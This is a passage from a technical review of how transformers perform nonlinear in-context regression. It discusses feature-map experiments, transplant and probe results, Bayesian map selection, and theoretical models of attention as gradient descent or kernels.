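| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Adding two 10-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The marker task is the most relevant here. The prompt lists up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, then repeats one marker, and the network must output the value that followed it. Markers and values alternate just as inputs and labels do in the regression prompts. In one random network, Zhong and Andreas found a first-layer head that attends from each value to its marker, and a second-layer head that attends from the repeated marker to the right value. These untrained layers do something close to the copying step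 in regression. The last column of the table also matches the transplant closely, because everything after the input layer is frozen.

Zhong and Andreas explain this as subspace selection. A wide random network computes many things in different parts of its hidden space, and training the embeddings moves the inputs into a part where the computation happens to be useful. In the transplant, the trained block might likewise move inputs into a part of the frozen layers' hidden space where those layers can do regression, even if the original network never used them that way.

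Random networks were much worse at storing facts. On a memorisation task with two-layer networks of width 128, the random network recalled 4.53% of the associations and the fully trained network recalled 80.54%. This would be a good defence if the transplanted layers had to supply a particular feature map, which a random network would not contain. But linear regression is a general procedure with little to memorise, so it is more like the tasks on which random networks did well.

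Still, the results carry over to regression only in part. An embedding table gives each marker its own vector, which training can adjust separately, whereas the linear layers in the transplant have just 21 columns for all possible inputs. The parentheses task also has a tiny vocabulary, of four tokens, but there training the read-out alone already reaches 92.3%. The random networks were also four times as wide as the transplanted one, and width matters because subspace selection works best when the computation needs few dimensions compared with the width. A width of 32 was enough for Fu and colleagues' trained transformers, which is an eighth of the 256 available here, so it is hard to predict what a random network of this size would do.

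The bigger difference is that regression at low noise requires a prediction with an error of about 0.02, whereas the marker task requires picking the right token. If the trained block puts each input beside its label and multiplies the two, the random layers average the products over the prompt, and something then multiplies the average by the new input, the result is one gradient step. With the best step size, its risk after 40 examples is about 0.36. Reducing that to 0.02 takes many more coordinated multiplications, which random layers seem unlikely to supply, even with a well-trained block in front.

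The work of Zhong and Andreas weakens the results for the two linear layers more than the near-optimal one, because random layers might also perform reasonably well. But the near-optimal result comes from the setting with the strongest input layer, so neither establishes by itself that the upper layers learned to fit linear models.

### Controls that would settle it

The obvious control is to repeat the whole experiment with random weights in layers 5 to 12, but random starting weights are usually much smaller than trained ones. At the starting values that Zhong and Andreas use, a head in a network of width 256 typically produces attention scores of only about 0.1, so it spreads its attention almost evenly over the prompt. Shuffling the entries within each trained matrix would keep their sizes while destroying what the network learned. If the shuffled layers also came close to the optimum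 with the block in front, we could learn nothing about the original training from the transplant. If they stayed near 0.36 or above, that would largely answer the objection from random transformers.

Moving the cut would test whether the stages divide where the probes indicate. If copying ends around layer 6, a transplant of layers 7 to 12 should work much better with the linear-copy layer than with the plain linear one, because the transplanted layers would have no copying head. Cutting after layer 2 should hurt performance with both linear layers, because the frozen part would include layers that compute unneeded features. If every cut gave about the same result, the frozen layers would look more like a general-purpose network than a separate linear solver.

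The experiment also needs to vary the strength of the input layer. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) uses a similar design to explore whether a pretrained language model has learned anything useful for in-context learning of Boolean functions. It freezes GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and trains new input and output layers. The input layer is a one-layer ReLU network applied to each input separately, so it can reshape an input but not move information between tokens. Such a layer would suit the regression transplant well. If it did as well as the full block, the block's advantage would not come from copying.

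A control task, similar to those that Hewitt and Liang use for probes, would show how specialised the frozen layers are. One could train the same input layers on labels such as |⟨w, x⟩|, which no linear model can fit. If the frozen layers only fit linear models, they should do badly on this task. If they did well after the same amount of training, their success on linear regression would be much weaker evidence that they specialise in fitting linear models.

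The most convincing version of this test would involve no training on the new problem. One could fit a linear map that predicts the intact network's hidden states after layer 4 from the features, the label and the position. New vectors with the same mean and covariance as the original features, along with labels that are linear in them, would then go through this map, and the frozen upper layers would predict the labels. If the predictions still came close to ridge regression, the explanation could not be that a trained input layer had done part of the regression itself or had found inputs on which even a random network would do well, because the map is fitted only to reproduce hidden states. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the hidden states may contain something the upper layers need that a linear map leaves out.

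## When several feature maps are possible: fitting and selecting

Guo and colleagues also train transformers on a harder task with K = 3 or 6 feature maps, which they draw at random and then keep fixed. All maps have three layers and 20 features. Each prompt uses one map throughout and has its own task weights. The prompt includes no label for the map, and the inputs look the same under every map, so the network can identify the map only from how the labels depend on the inputs.

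To compute several feature maps, the lower layers only need to be wider. K small MLPs side by side form one MLP of the same depth, so the exact construction for a single map still works, with a width of 150 for three maps and 270 for six. The trained networks have a width of 256. Fitting is harder. It is better to fit each map separately and work out which one the prompt uses than to join the feature vectors and run a single ridge regression on the result. With three maps, the joined vector has 60 entries, and 40 examples can't determine 60 weights, only 20 of which matter in any one prompt.

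### The optimal predictor

The best prediction is still the mean of the label given everything observed. Splitting this mean by map gives

ŷᵢ = Σⱼ πᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ ŷᵢ⁽ʲ⁾,

where ŷᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the feature-ridge prediction under map Φⱼ, and πᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the probability, given the examples so far, that the prompt uses Φⱼ. All maps are equally likely at the start, so by Bayes' rule πᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is proportional to the probability density of the past labels under Φⱼ. This density is a product with one factor per label, each conditional on the earlier labels. Under Φⱼ, the label yₖ is normal with mean ŷₖ⁽ʲ⁾ and variance

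vₖ⁽ʲ⁾ = σ² + σ² φᵀ(FᵀF + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ φ.

Here φ is Φⱼ(xₖ), and the rows of F are the feature vectors of the examples before xₖ. The first term is the label noise and the second is the remaining uncertainty about the weights. Multiplying the factors gives

πᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ ∝ exp( −½ Σₖ₍ₖ<ᵢ₎ [ (yₖ − ŷₖ⁽ʲ⁾)² / vₖ⁽ʲ⁾ + ln vₖ⁽ʲ⁾ ] ).

A map therefore gets a high weight if its ridge predictions were close to the labels that followed. The logarithm penalises vague predictions.

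Suppose the two-example problem with σ = 0.5 and τ = 1 has two possible maps. The map from before gives two half-lines with different slopes. The other map is the input itself, which gives a straight line through the origin. The examples are again (1, 2) and (−2, −2), and the new input is 3. Both maps predict 0 for the first label with the same variance, so only the second label distinguishes them.

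| | Half-lines | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the second label, −2 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Variance of that prediction | 4.25 | 1.05 |
| Density at −2 | 0.121 | 0.196 |
| Weight after two examples | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Prediction at the new input | 4.8 | 3.43 |
| Weight if the third label is 6 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The optimal prediction is 0.38 · 4.8 + 0.62 · 3.43, or about 3.95. The labels came from the half-lines, but after two examples the straight line has more weight because its prediction was narrower and still fairly close. A third label reverses this order. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that the best predictor hedges between families of tasks while a short prompt fits several of them, and should specialise only once the family is clear.

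### The formula as printed

In the formula that Guo and colleagues print, the weights are the softmax of

Σₖ₍ₖ≤ᵢ₎ (yₖ − ŷₖ⁽ʲ⁾)² / σ².

This expression lacks the minus sign, so the map with the worst predictions gets the most weight. Applied to the three labels above, it would give the straight line a weight of more than 0.999. The sum also includes yᵢ, the label that the network has to predict. The expression also omits the factor ½ and the logarithm, and uses σ² in place of the variance vₖ⁽ʲ⁾.

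The σ² would be correct in a simpler problem. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) draw each prompt's weight vector from a finite list that the optimal predictor knows. Given the vector, noise is the only uncertainty left, so every label has variance σ². Their formula has the minus sign and the ½, and sums only over labels already seen.

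When the predictor must also infer the weights, using σ² as the variance of each label makes it much too confident early in the prompt. At σ = 0.1, the true variance of the first label is 101 times σ². In the two-map example, with the other mistakes corrected, using σ² would raise the straight line's weight after two labels from 0.62 to 0.994.

The missing minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because a baseline that favoured the worst map would have a high risk, and Guo and colleagues' transformers come close to their baseline. It is harder to tell whether σ² was also in the code. If it was, the baseline's risk would be too high on short prompts, and a well-trained transformer should beat it there.

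### Risks against the optimum and the oracle

Guo and colleagues report in their appendix that the transformers' risk consistently matches that of the Bayes-optimal predictor, but in the main text they write that it only approaches that level, and less closely than with a single map. Any shortfall could partly come from shorter training. These runs last 150,000 steps with 64 prompts per map per step, so the network trains on 9.6 million prompts from each map, half as many as in the single-map experiments.

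They also compare the transformers with an oracle ridge regression that knows the right map. The oracle does better than both the transformers and the Bayes-optimal predictor, and its lead grows slightly between three maps and six. Theory also suggests a small gap. The optimal predictor starts by giving the true map a probability of 1/K, so it gives the whole sequence of labels at least 1/K of the probability density that the oracle gives it. Not knowing the map therefore lowers the total log probability of the prompt's 41 labels by at most ln K, which is 1.1 for three maps and 1.8 for six.

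The test prompts all come from one map, which weakens the comparison. With a single map, near-optimal risk meant that the network's predictions agreed with the optimal ones on almost all prompts. In the mixture, near-optimal risk implies this only when the risk is averaged over all K maps. A network biased towards Φ₁ could beat the Bayes-optimal predictor on prompts from Φ₁ and do worse on the others, so the network needs to be tested on prompts from each map.

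*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* examines more than risk for an easier mixture of two feature maps. One map returns the five-entry input unchanged, and the other takes the hyperbolic tangent of each entry. With enough training prompts, the transformer's error follows that of the optimal mixture almost exactly, and the regression coefficients implied by its outputs also behave like the optimal ones. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) uses two families that differ in their weights instead of their features, one with dense weight vectors and the other with sparse ones. A network trained on both families succeeds if it does about as well on each as a network trained on that family alone. The single-family networks have much higher errors on prompts from the other family.

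### What the probes find

Guo and colleagues probe two transformers trained on three maps, one transformer at each noise level, to see how the networks combine fitting and selection. Besides probing for the features, they probe the x-tokens for the three ridge predictions and the three weights πᵢ⁽ʲ⁾.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge predictions for all maps | error starts to fall at layer 4 | similar |
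| Selection weights | error drops suddenly at layer 10 | similar |
| Features in the upper layers | true map's are the most readable | no clear difference between maps |
| Ridge predictions at the last layer | true map's is far more readable | all maps' are readable |

At σ = 0.1, the features of all three maps are most readable at the x-tokens after layer 3, and they are about equally readable there. This makes sense if the lower layers compute features before the network has used any labels, because without labels nothing indicates which map applies. Guo and colleagues find it surprising that this is one layer earlier than for a single three-layer map. The difference may be due to chance, since there is only one network per setting.

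In the upper layers, the true map's features become the most readable, and the gap between them and the other maps' features widens. By the last layer, the error for those other features is back at the level of the raw input. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network fits a linear model under each map and then selects one at layer 10.

The fall in error from layer 4 is weaker evidence for three separate fits than it seems, because the three ridge predictions are probably similar. For a three-layer map, a linear function of the input with an intercept accounts for about four fifths of the features' mean square, so even a wrong map can predict much of the label. Suppose the hidden state held only the true map's prediction, and the wrong maps' predictions had the same variance and a correlation of 0.8 with it. A probe trained on prompts from all three maps would then have an error of only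 0.25, even though the network had fitted only one model.

The network may start comparing the maps before layer 10, despite the sudden drop there. The weights are a sharply nonlinear function of the accumulated squared errors. A network could add up these errors over several layers and apply the softmax at layer 10, and a linear probe for the weights would detect mainly the softmax step. If the gap between the maps' features appears before layer 10, the network must have computed some evidence about the map by then. A probe for the accumulated errors would show how early the network begins to gather this evidence.

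### Selecting while fitting or after fitting

Guo and colleagues conjecture from the differences between the two networks that transformers use two strategies. At low noise, the network selects among the maps while fitting them, and drops those that do badly before their fits are complete. At high noise, it finishes fitting every map and then selects the best. This would make sense because a few nearly noise-free labels can rule out a wrong map, while noisy labels leave several maps plausible for longer.

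Guo and colleagues say that the conjecture needs more experiments and theory. It rests on probes of two networks, without any intervention. The ridge penalty could also explain the contrast at the last layer. At σ = 0.1 the penalty is tiny, so a regression on a wrong map fits the part of the labels that the map can't explain as if it were signal. With about 20 examples and 20 features, its predictions can become erratic. The heavier penalty at σ = 0.5 makes the maps' predictions more alike by keeping them all small and smooth. A probe might then recover all three maps' predictions from the network's final answer alone, even if the network used the same strategy at both noise levels. Fitting the probe to the network's output, instead of its whole last hidden state, would test this.

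The optimal predictor averages the maps' predictions rather than selecting the best map. Pathak and colleagues tested this difference on their mixture of known weight vectors, with a transformer of the same depth and width. They measured the mean squared distance between the transformer's predictions and those of several methods, including picking the best-fitting vector. The optimal average was the closest in every setting. A transformer trained on feature maps probably also averages when the evidence is unclear, though Guo and colleagues don't report this comparison.

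### Algorithm selection

Bai and colleagues introduced selecting after fitting, which they call post-ICL validation (ICL stands for in-context learning). In their construction, the transformer splits the prompt's examples into a training part and a validation part, runs K algorithms on the training part and measures each one's error on the validation part. Three further layers then combine the predictors whose validation errors are close to the lowest and output the result. The K algorithms can, for instance, be ridge regressions with different penalties. They prove that such a transformer is nearly optimal on linear regression when the noise level varies between prompts.

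The proof bounds the excess risk by a constant times (ln K / N)^(1/3), where K is the number of noise levels and N is the number of examples. If the constant were 1, the bound would be about 0.3 for three noise levels and 40 examples, so it is useful mainly for much longer prompts. In the experiments, a single trained transformer comes close to the optimal risk at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, and does better than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. The paper does not establish how trained transformers make the selection.

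Holding out half of 40 examples for validation would leave only 20 to fit each feature map's 20 weights. The optimal weighting of the maps doesn't require a validation split, because each label is used first to test the existing fit and then to improve it. A transformer that predicts at every x-token could use the labels in the same way. If the xₖ-token holds each map's prediction for yₖ, an attention head can copy these predictions to the yₖ-token, where an MLP can compute the squared errors. A later head can average the errors over the prompt. If Guo and colleagues' networks select maps this way, they would need a second copying step after the fitting, which a probe for yₖ − ŷₖ⁽ʲ⁾ at the y-tokens could detect.

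Bai and colleagues also describe the reverse order, pre-ICL testing, in which the network tests the data before fitting. In their example, one attention layer checks whether all labels are 0 or 1, and the network then uses logistic regression if they are and linear regression if they are not. No such simple check on the labels would distinguish the feature maps, but a network could still test them before fitting. Under map Φⱼ, the product of two labels yₖ and yₗ averages τ²⟨Φⱼ(xₖ), Φⱼ(xₗ)⟩, so the network could compare products of labels with these inner products without estimating any weights. Guo and colleagues do not consider this option in their conjecture.

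Some mixtures require a network to alternate between selecting and fitting. *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* (2024) studies prompts in which each example can follow either w or −w. Its construction estimates the probability that each example follows w or −w, uses those probabilities to refit w by gradient descent, and repeats. When the candidates are feature maps, the whole prompt uses one map, so a network can fit a linear model for each map separately.

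The evidence on trained networks is stronger for a discrete version of the problem. In *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), each sequence has a fixed but unknown lag, and the next symbol depends on the symbol that many places back. A three-layer construction gives each possible lag its own head, scores the lags by how well they explain the sequence so far, and copies the symbol at the best-scoring lag. Its attention patterns resemble those of trained transformers. Regression has no comparable match between a construction and a trained network, and *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) still lists how transformers select the right rule in context as an open question.

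## Other models: the split built in, or no separate feature stage

Guo and colleagues built a transformer by hand that computes features first and then fits the weights. Their construction shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them or that nonlinear in-context regression needs two stages. Proofs about training mostly cover much smaller models with a single attention layer. Several of these models have an MLP before the attention, so the architecture imposes the split and training only has to find the features. Other models can make the same predictions without a separate feature stage. All of these models put an input and its label in the same token, so they don't need to copy the two together.

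### Gradient steps on the output of an MLP

The simplest model with a built-in split comes from von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. They apply an MLP m to each input before the attention layer, so the token (xᵢ, yᵢ) becomes (m(xᵢ), yᵢ). The attention layer that takes a gradient step on raw inputs now takes one on

(1/2N) Σᵢ (⟨w, m(xᵢ)⟩ − yᵢ)².

If only the first layer has an MLP, each later attention layer can take another step on the same features. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest this as one way to build a deeper network, and leave open whether MLPs in later layers change the features between steps.

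They test the idea with a single step on sine waves. Each prompt contains 10 points on a curve a·sin(x + ρ), with a new height a between 0.1 and 5 and a new shift ρ between 0 and π. The shift seems to make the task nonlinear in its unknowns, but

a·sin(x + ρ) = (a·cos ρ)·sin x + (a·sin ρ)·cos x.

Every curve is therefore a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, and only the weights differ between curves. This is the kind of task Guo and colleagues study, with two features.

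Von Oswald and colleagues train a network that maps each token to 40 entries, then applies an MLP with 160 hidden units and one attention layer without a softmax. In one version, they train all the parameters. In the other, they fix the attention layer so that it performs exactly one gradient step, and train only the part before it. The two versions reach about the same loss and produce similar curves both before and after the attention layer uses the examples.

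The starting curve matters here because the weights do not all average to zero. Since ρ lies between 0 and π, the weight on cos x is always positive and averages about 1.62. The best guess without any examples is then about 1.62·cos x, which the MLP can store.

This is good evidence that training can produce both the features and a gradient step when the architecture puts them in that order. But both versions start from the same random MLP weights, which makes similar results more likely. The MLP also receives both the input and the label for every example, so its output depends on both, whereas the theory assumes it depends only on the input.

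### When training must find the right features

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, analyse how such an MLP learns. Their tasks have labels ⟨v, f(x)⟩, where f is a fixed map to k features and v is new in each prompt. The model has an MLP h with k outputs and one attention layer without a softmax, and it predicts

ŷ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ W h(x).

Training adjusts h and the k × k matrix W. The analysis assumes an infinitely wide MLP and infinitely long prompts.

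Long prompts make a single attention layer sufficient. If h equals f, the average of yᵢf(xᵢ) over infinitely many examples is Cv, where C is the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ. This matrix is the same in every prompt, so the network can store its inverse in W and recover v exactly with one preconditioned gradient step. With only 40 examples and little noise, a single step leaves the risk far above the optimum, because the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over so few examples varies by chance from prompt to prompt.

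Even with infinitely long prompts, the loss is not convex in the MLP's parameters, so gradient descent could get stuck. Kim and Suzuki first assume that W adapts much faster than the MLP and always has its best value for the current h, which is the solution to an ordinary least-squares problem. They then prove that the remaining loss has no local minima except global ones. They do this by mixing a small share of neurons from the true feature network, suitably rotated, into the current MLP. Unless the MLP is optimal, some such mixture either lowers the loss directly or gives a direction in which the loss curves downwards.

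At a global minimum, h(x) = R f(x) for some invertible matrix R, so the network learns the true features up to a linear transformation, which W can undo. A linear probe would therefore recover this model's features perfectly. This is a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to work on in-context regression, but it depends on every operation between the features and the prediction being linear. In a 12-layer transformer, later MLPs could also undo a nonlinear distortion, so training favors linearly readable features less strongly.

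Even without bad local minima, training can stall at saddle points, where the loss is flat but not minimal. Kim and Suzuki argue that training avoids these from almost every starting point, though they acknowledge that "almost every" is hard to define precisely for infinitely wide networks. Their proof of how fast the loss falls to zero applies only once the loss is already fairly low, and it requires an additional rule that sometimes replaces a fraction of the neurons with new random ones. The theory also requires a smooth, bounded activation function, which rules out ReLUs.

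Their experiments are closer to ordinary training because they train the MLP and W together, using 500 sigmoid neurons, 20 inputs, 5 features, and 10,000 prompts of 1,000 examples each. The loss falls much as it does when W is always kept at its best value, which supports that simplification. The prompts are long enough that the single step's error is well under 1% of the label variance, so most of the fitting problem in the upper layers of Guo and colleagues' transformers doesn't arise here.

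The MLP also determines which tasks the model can learn. Kim and Suzuki show that zero loss is possible exactly when the features belong to the Barron space, the functions that an infinitely wide two-layer network can represent with weights of limited total size. This space includes all sufficiently smooth functions. With N neurons, the smallest achievable loss falls at least as fast as 1/N. On a task that is not linear in the features, the model should do about as well as the best linear combination of the features.

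### Learning a subspace and a polynomial basis

In *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024), each label is a polynomial of a single number ⟨β, x⟩ plus noise. Every direction β lies in one fixed subspace whose dimension r is much smaller than the input dimension d, although the features seem to change from prompt to prompt because both β and the polynomial are new each time.

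One can still write the task with fixed features. Suppose that r = 2 and that u₁ and u₂ are the input's coordinates in the subspace. Then

(β₁u₁ + β₂u₂)² = β₁²u₁² + 2β₁β₂u₁u₂ + β₂²u₂².

The products u₁², u₁u₂ and u₂² are the same for every task, and β only changes their weights. For polynomials of degree up to P, the number of such products grows roughly as r^P.

Oko and colleagues again place a ReLU MLP before one attention layer without a softmax, and train the two parts in turn. They first update the MLP's weights with one large gradient step, averaged over many tasks. The tasks' different directions all lie in the subspace, so the average gradient and the new weights point into it too. They then redraw the MLP's biases at random and fit the attention matrix, which is a convex problem. The MLP supplies functions of the r relevant coordinates, and the attention layer estimates how strongly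 each polynomial product contributes to the labels in the prompt.

Their theorem shows that the number of examples needed in the prompt depends on r but not on d. A method that uses only the prompt needs at least about d examples, because it has to find β among all directions, and standard kernel methods need about d^P. The transformer learns the subspace during training, and the number of training tasks this requires grows as d^(Q+1) if the polynomials contain no terms below degree Q.

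The theorem describes how error scales, but its bound is too loose to be useful for actual prompt lengths. The bound contains the square root of r^(4P) divided by the number of examples. For r = 8 and P = 4, r^(4P) is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, which is more examples than fit in a computer's memory. Oko and colleagues therefore also train the 12-layer GPT-2 model of Garg and colleagues on such tasks. With r fixed at 8, the model's error curves for 16, 32 and 64 input dimensions nearly coincide, while raising r from 2 to 8 increases the number of examples it needs. At 16 and 32 dimensions, it also beats kernel ridge regression and a two-layer network trained on each prompt.

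The experiment makes it likely that the deep network stores the subspace, but it doesn't show that the network computes polynomial features there and fits a linear model to them. The network could instead project the inputs onto the subspace and use attention to compare them directly. A linear fit also isn't the best strategy for this task. At r = 8 with degrees 2 to 4, there are 486 polynomial features, but a task in the experiment has only nine free numbers, seven for the direction and two for the polynomial. A network that searched for the direction within each prompt could therefore need fewer examples. Oko and colleagues leave open whether transformers can do this.

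### Ridge regression in one attention layer

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Representations*, prove that training leads to ridge regression over a fixed feature map in a model with no MLP at all. They use one layer of ordinary softmax attention with H heads. The inputs come from a fixed list of K vectors v₁ to v_K. Every prompt gives labels for the first N of them, and the model has to predict the labels of all K. The label of vₖ is

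yₖ = ⟨λ, f(vₖ) + εₖ⟩,

where f is a fixed map to m features, λ is new in each prompt, and εₖ is normal noise with variance τ in each entry. The entries of λ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

The queries and keys use only the inputs and the values use only the labels, so the prediction for vₖ is a weighted sum of the N known labels. The weight on yᵢ is

cᵢₖ = Σₕ wₕₖ aₕᵢₖ,

where aₕᵢₖ is the attention that head h pays from vₖ to vᵢ, and wₕₖ is a number that training sets separately for each head and each input on the list. Training adjusts these numbers and one matrix per head that determines the attention.

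Yang and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent on the average loss shrinks the gap to the lowest possible loss by at least a constant factor per step. The trained model's predictions approach those of ridge regression on the features, with penalty mτ for the summed loss. When there are fewer examples than features, many values of λ fit the labels equally well, and the ridge penalty favours a small one. The result also holds for new values of λ of bounded size, including values unlike those in training.

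Fitting a ridge regression would normally take many layers, but one suffices here because every prompt contains the same inputs. The hard part of the kernel formula for ridge regression is inverting K, the matrix of inner products between the examples' features. K depends only on the inputs, so its inverse is the same for every prompt, and the model can store the resulting coefficients.

In the two-example problem, the examples have inputs 1 and −2, and the new input is 3. Without noise, the ridge coefficients are 3 and 0, so the prediction is three times the first label. For the weights (2, −1), the first label is 2 and the prediction is 6. For the weights (−3, 5), the first label is −3 and the prediction is −9. Both predictions are correct, although the model has estimated no weights. But if the first input were 2 instead of 1, its label under the weights (2, −1) would be 4, and the stored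 coefficients would give 12 instead of the correct 6.

The model needs several heads because softmax attention weights are always positive. For example, extending a straight line from points at 1 and 2 to a point at 3 means taking twice the second label minus the first. A single head gives both labels coefficients of the same sign, so opposite signs require at least two heads. The convergence proof needs a stronger condition, which holds for random starting values if there are at least as many heads as examples. In experiments with N = 30, training stalled with fewer than 30 heads and became unstable with 400.

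That condition also means that the attention patterns need almost no training. At the start of training, the H random patterns for each input already span all N dimensions, so suitable numbers wₕₖ can produce any coefficients. The main experiment, with K = 200 and H = 64, has 12,800 of these numbers for only 6,000 coefficients, so the model could leave its attention random and store the solution as a table.

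The network in this experiment has to memorise the features. Yang and colleagues draw every vector vₖ and its feature vector f(vₖ) independently at random, so there is no pattern from which a network could work out the features of an input outside the list. They describe prediction for inputs without a label in the current prompt as generalisation to unseen examples, but all of these inputs appeared in other prompts during training.

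Yang and colleagues also conclude that the trained model overfits when there are more examples than features. This is true only relative to the benchmark they call the best possible choice, a ridge regression with penalty Nτ instead of mτ. The noise in a label has variance mτ on average and each entry of λ has variance 1, so mτ is the right penalty for the training tasks. The benchmark's prediction is also a weighted sum of the known labels, and the trained model approaches the lowest expected error of any predictor of that form, so the benchmark cannot have a lower average error on those tasks.

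Yang and colleagues write that training naturally produces a solution with the same property as the one Guo and colleagues constructed. This is true of the predictions but not of the mechanism. Guo and colleagues draw new inputs for every prompt, so their networks cannot store the inverse matrix and must solve a new regression each time.

### Attention as a kernel

A network can also handle new inputs in every prompt without computing features, if its attention measures how similar two inputs' feature vectors are. For example, the squared inner product ⟨x, x′⟩² equals the inner product of two feature vectors, one containing all the pairwise products of the entries of x and the other those of x′, suitably scaled. When x has 20 entries, there are 210 different products, but squaring ⟨x, x′⟩ avoids computing any of them. A function κ(x, x′) that equals an inner product of features is called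 a kernel.

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, replace the softmax with such a function. Each example's token keeps its input and stores a residual, which starts as the label. In every layer, attention updates all residuals at once:

eⱼ ← eⱼ − r Σᵢ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) eᵢ,

where i runs over the examples and r is a step size. The token of the new input follows the same rule but starts at zero, so it accumulates the prediction with a minus sign. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is gradient descent on the prediction function itself, and not on a list of weights.

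In the two-example problem, κ is 1 for the first example with itself, 4 for the second with itself and 0 between them. The new input has a similarity of 3 to the first example and 0 to the second. With r = 0.25, one layer changes the residuals from 2 and −2 to 1.5 and 0, and the prediction becomes 1.5. The next layer raises the prediction to 2.63. Gradient descent on the two weights makes the same predictions, but here no token contains the features or the weights.

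Suppose the labels come from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly normal. If its covariance matches κ, the predictions become Bayes-optimal as the number of layers grows. The noiseless version of Guo and colleagues' task is an example, with κ proportional to ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩. With noisy labels, running the iteration to convergence would fit the noise, so a network would have to stop early or include a penalty.

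The earlier argument for readable features does not apply here, because it relies on attention computing ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩ as the plain inner product of a query and a key. Nonlinear attention applies its nonlinearity after the inner product, so the query may contain only the raw input. A transformer of this type could be optimal even if no linear probe can recover Φ(x) from its activations.

A standard transformer can't use just any kernel, though, because softmax attention always uses an exponential, while the best kernel depends on the feature map. Cheng and colleagues prove that heads with different activations can combine to form other kernels, but Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025), in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, object that this still requires redesigning the attention for each class of functions. An ordinary network would more likely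 use its MLPs to compensate for the mismatch, and would then contain partly processed features.

The results on training are also weaker than those on what the model can represent. Cheng and colleagues show that their solution is a stationary point, where the gradient of the training loss is zero, if the data meet symmetry assumptions and attention is prevented from changing the inputs. Without that constraint on attention, they find a different stationary point, which alternates gradient steps with transformations of the inputs. Training need not converge to a given stationary point, but they report that their experiments consistently reach both solutions. In the second, the network keeps changing its representation of the inputs after it has begun to fit the data.

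### Computing features between attention steps

Sun and colleagues show why some nonlinearity is necessary. In a stack of linear attention layers without MLPs, the examples can influence one another in complicated ways, but the new input doesn't influence them, so each layer multiplies the new input's token by a matrix that depends only on the examples. The prediction is therefore linear in the new input, apart from a constant, however many layers there are. With normally distributed inputs, such a network can't have a lower expected error than the best linear function.

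Sun and colleagues add gated MLP layers, which many current language models use in some form. In their simplified version, each new entry is the product of two weighted sums of the token's entries. One layer can compute x₁x₂, x₁² and every other product of two inputs. A quadratic function is linear in these products, so a linear attention layer can then take one gradient step on the function's coefficients. A single block has the same split as the models of Kim and Suzuki and of Oko and colleagues.

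Their theorem gives the error of one block on random quadratic functions as

((d + 2)(d + 1) + d) / 2n

for n examples. This cannot be right for the tasks as they define them. With 20 inputs and 40 examples, the formula gives about 6. The function has 231 independent coefficients with variance 1, and 40 examples leave at least 191 directions undetermined, so no method could have an expected error below about 190. The formula would fit labels rescaled to a mean square of about 1. An error of 6 is then worse than always predicting zero, and an error of 0.1 would take about 2,400 examples. The conclusion that the error falls in proportion to 1/n is still sound, but a single step needs very long prompts.

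A single block must also be able to hold all the features at once. Sun and colleagues prove that, for any type of MLP, the best one has to capture every nonlinear feature in the target function. For quadratic functions of 20 inputs, 231 entries are enough. Cubic functions of the same inputs have 1,771 coefficients, far more than the hidden states of Guo and colleagues' transformers could hold.

Deeper networks can get around this by dividing the features among their blocks. Each block computes one group of features, improves the weights for that group, and passes the residuals to the next block. Sun and colleagues call this block-coordinate descent and use it to learn polynomials of higher degree. In the two-example problem, the first block might compute only max(x, 0) and fit the weight 2, leaving residuals of 0 and −2. The second block would then compute max(−x, 0) and fit the weight −1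 to those residuals.

One pass is enough there because the two features are never both nonzero. Overlapping features, such as those from random leaky-ReLU layers, need several passes because changing one group's weights changes the best weights for the others. The network would have to keep each group or recompute it in later layers. It would start fitting before it had computed all the features, and no single layer would necessarily contain them all.

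### What these models imply for a deep transformer

All of these models rely on something that stays the same across tasks, but they store it in different places.

| Model | Where the nonlinearity sits | What stays fixed across tasks | Implication for a deep trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues, sine waves | MLP before attention | Two features, sin x and cos x | Training can find features and a gradient step if the order is given |
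| Kim and Suzuki | Very wide MLP before attention | All k features | Learned features may differ from the true ones by a linear map |
| Oko and colleagues | MLP before attention | The subspace, and polynomial features on it | Training can store structure that shortens the prompts needed |
| Yang and colleagues | Stored coefficients for each input | The features and the inputs themselves | Little, because the inputs normally change |
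| Cheng and colleagues | Inside the attention function | The kernel | Optimal predictions do not require readable features |
| Sun and colleagues, deep version | Gated MLPs between attention layers | The polynomial features | Feature computation and fitting can overlap |

The proofs about training don't show that a deep transformer would learn to separate computing features from fitting a linear model. Von Oswald, Kim and Oko and their colleagues all use models in which the MLP cannot act after the attention layer, which rules out the alternatives to this separation. A 12-layer GPT-2 has nonlinear attention and an MLP in every layer, and could combine all of these methods.

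The number of features may affect which solution the transformer learns. Guo and colleagues' main experiments use 20 features, and the hidden states have ample room to hold them all before fitting begins. They don't have room for 300, at least if the network stores each feature in its own independent direction, so training should then be more likely to produce a network that divides the features among layers. Greater overlap between the two stages in networks trained on maps with more features would support this explanation.

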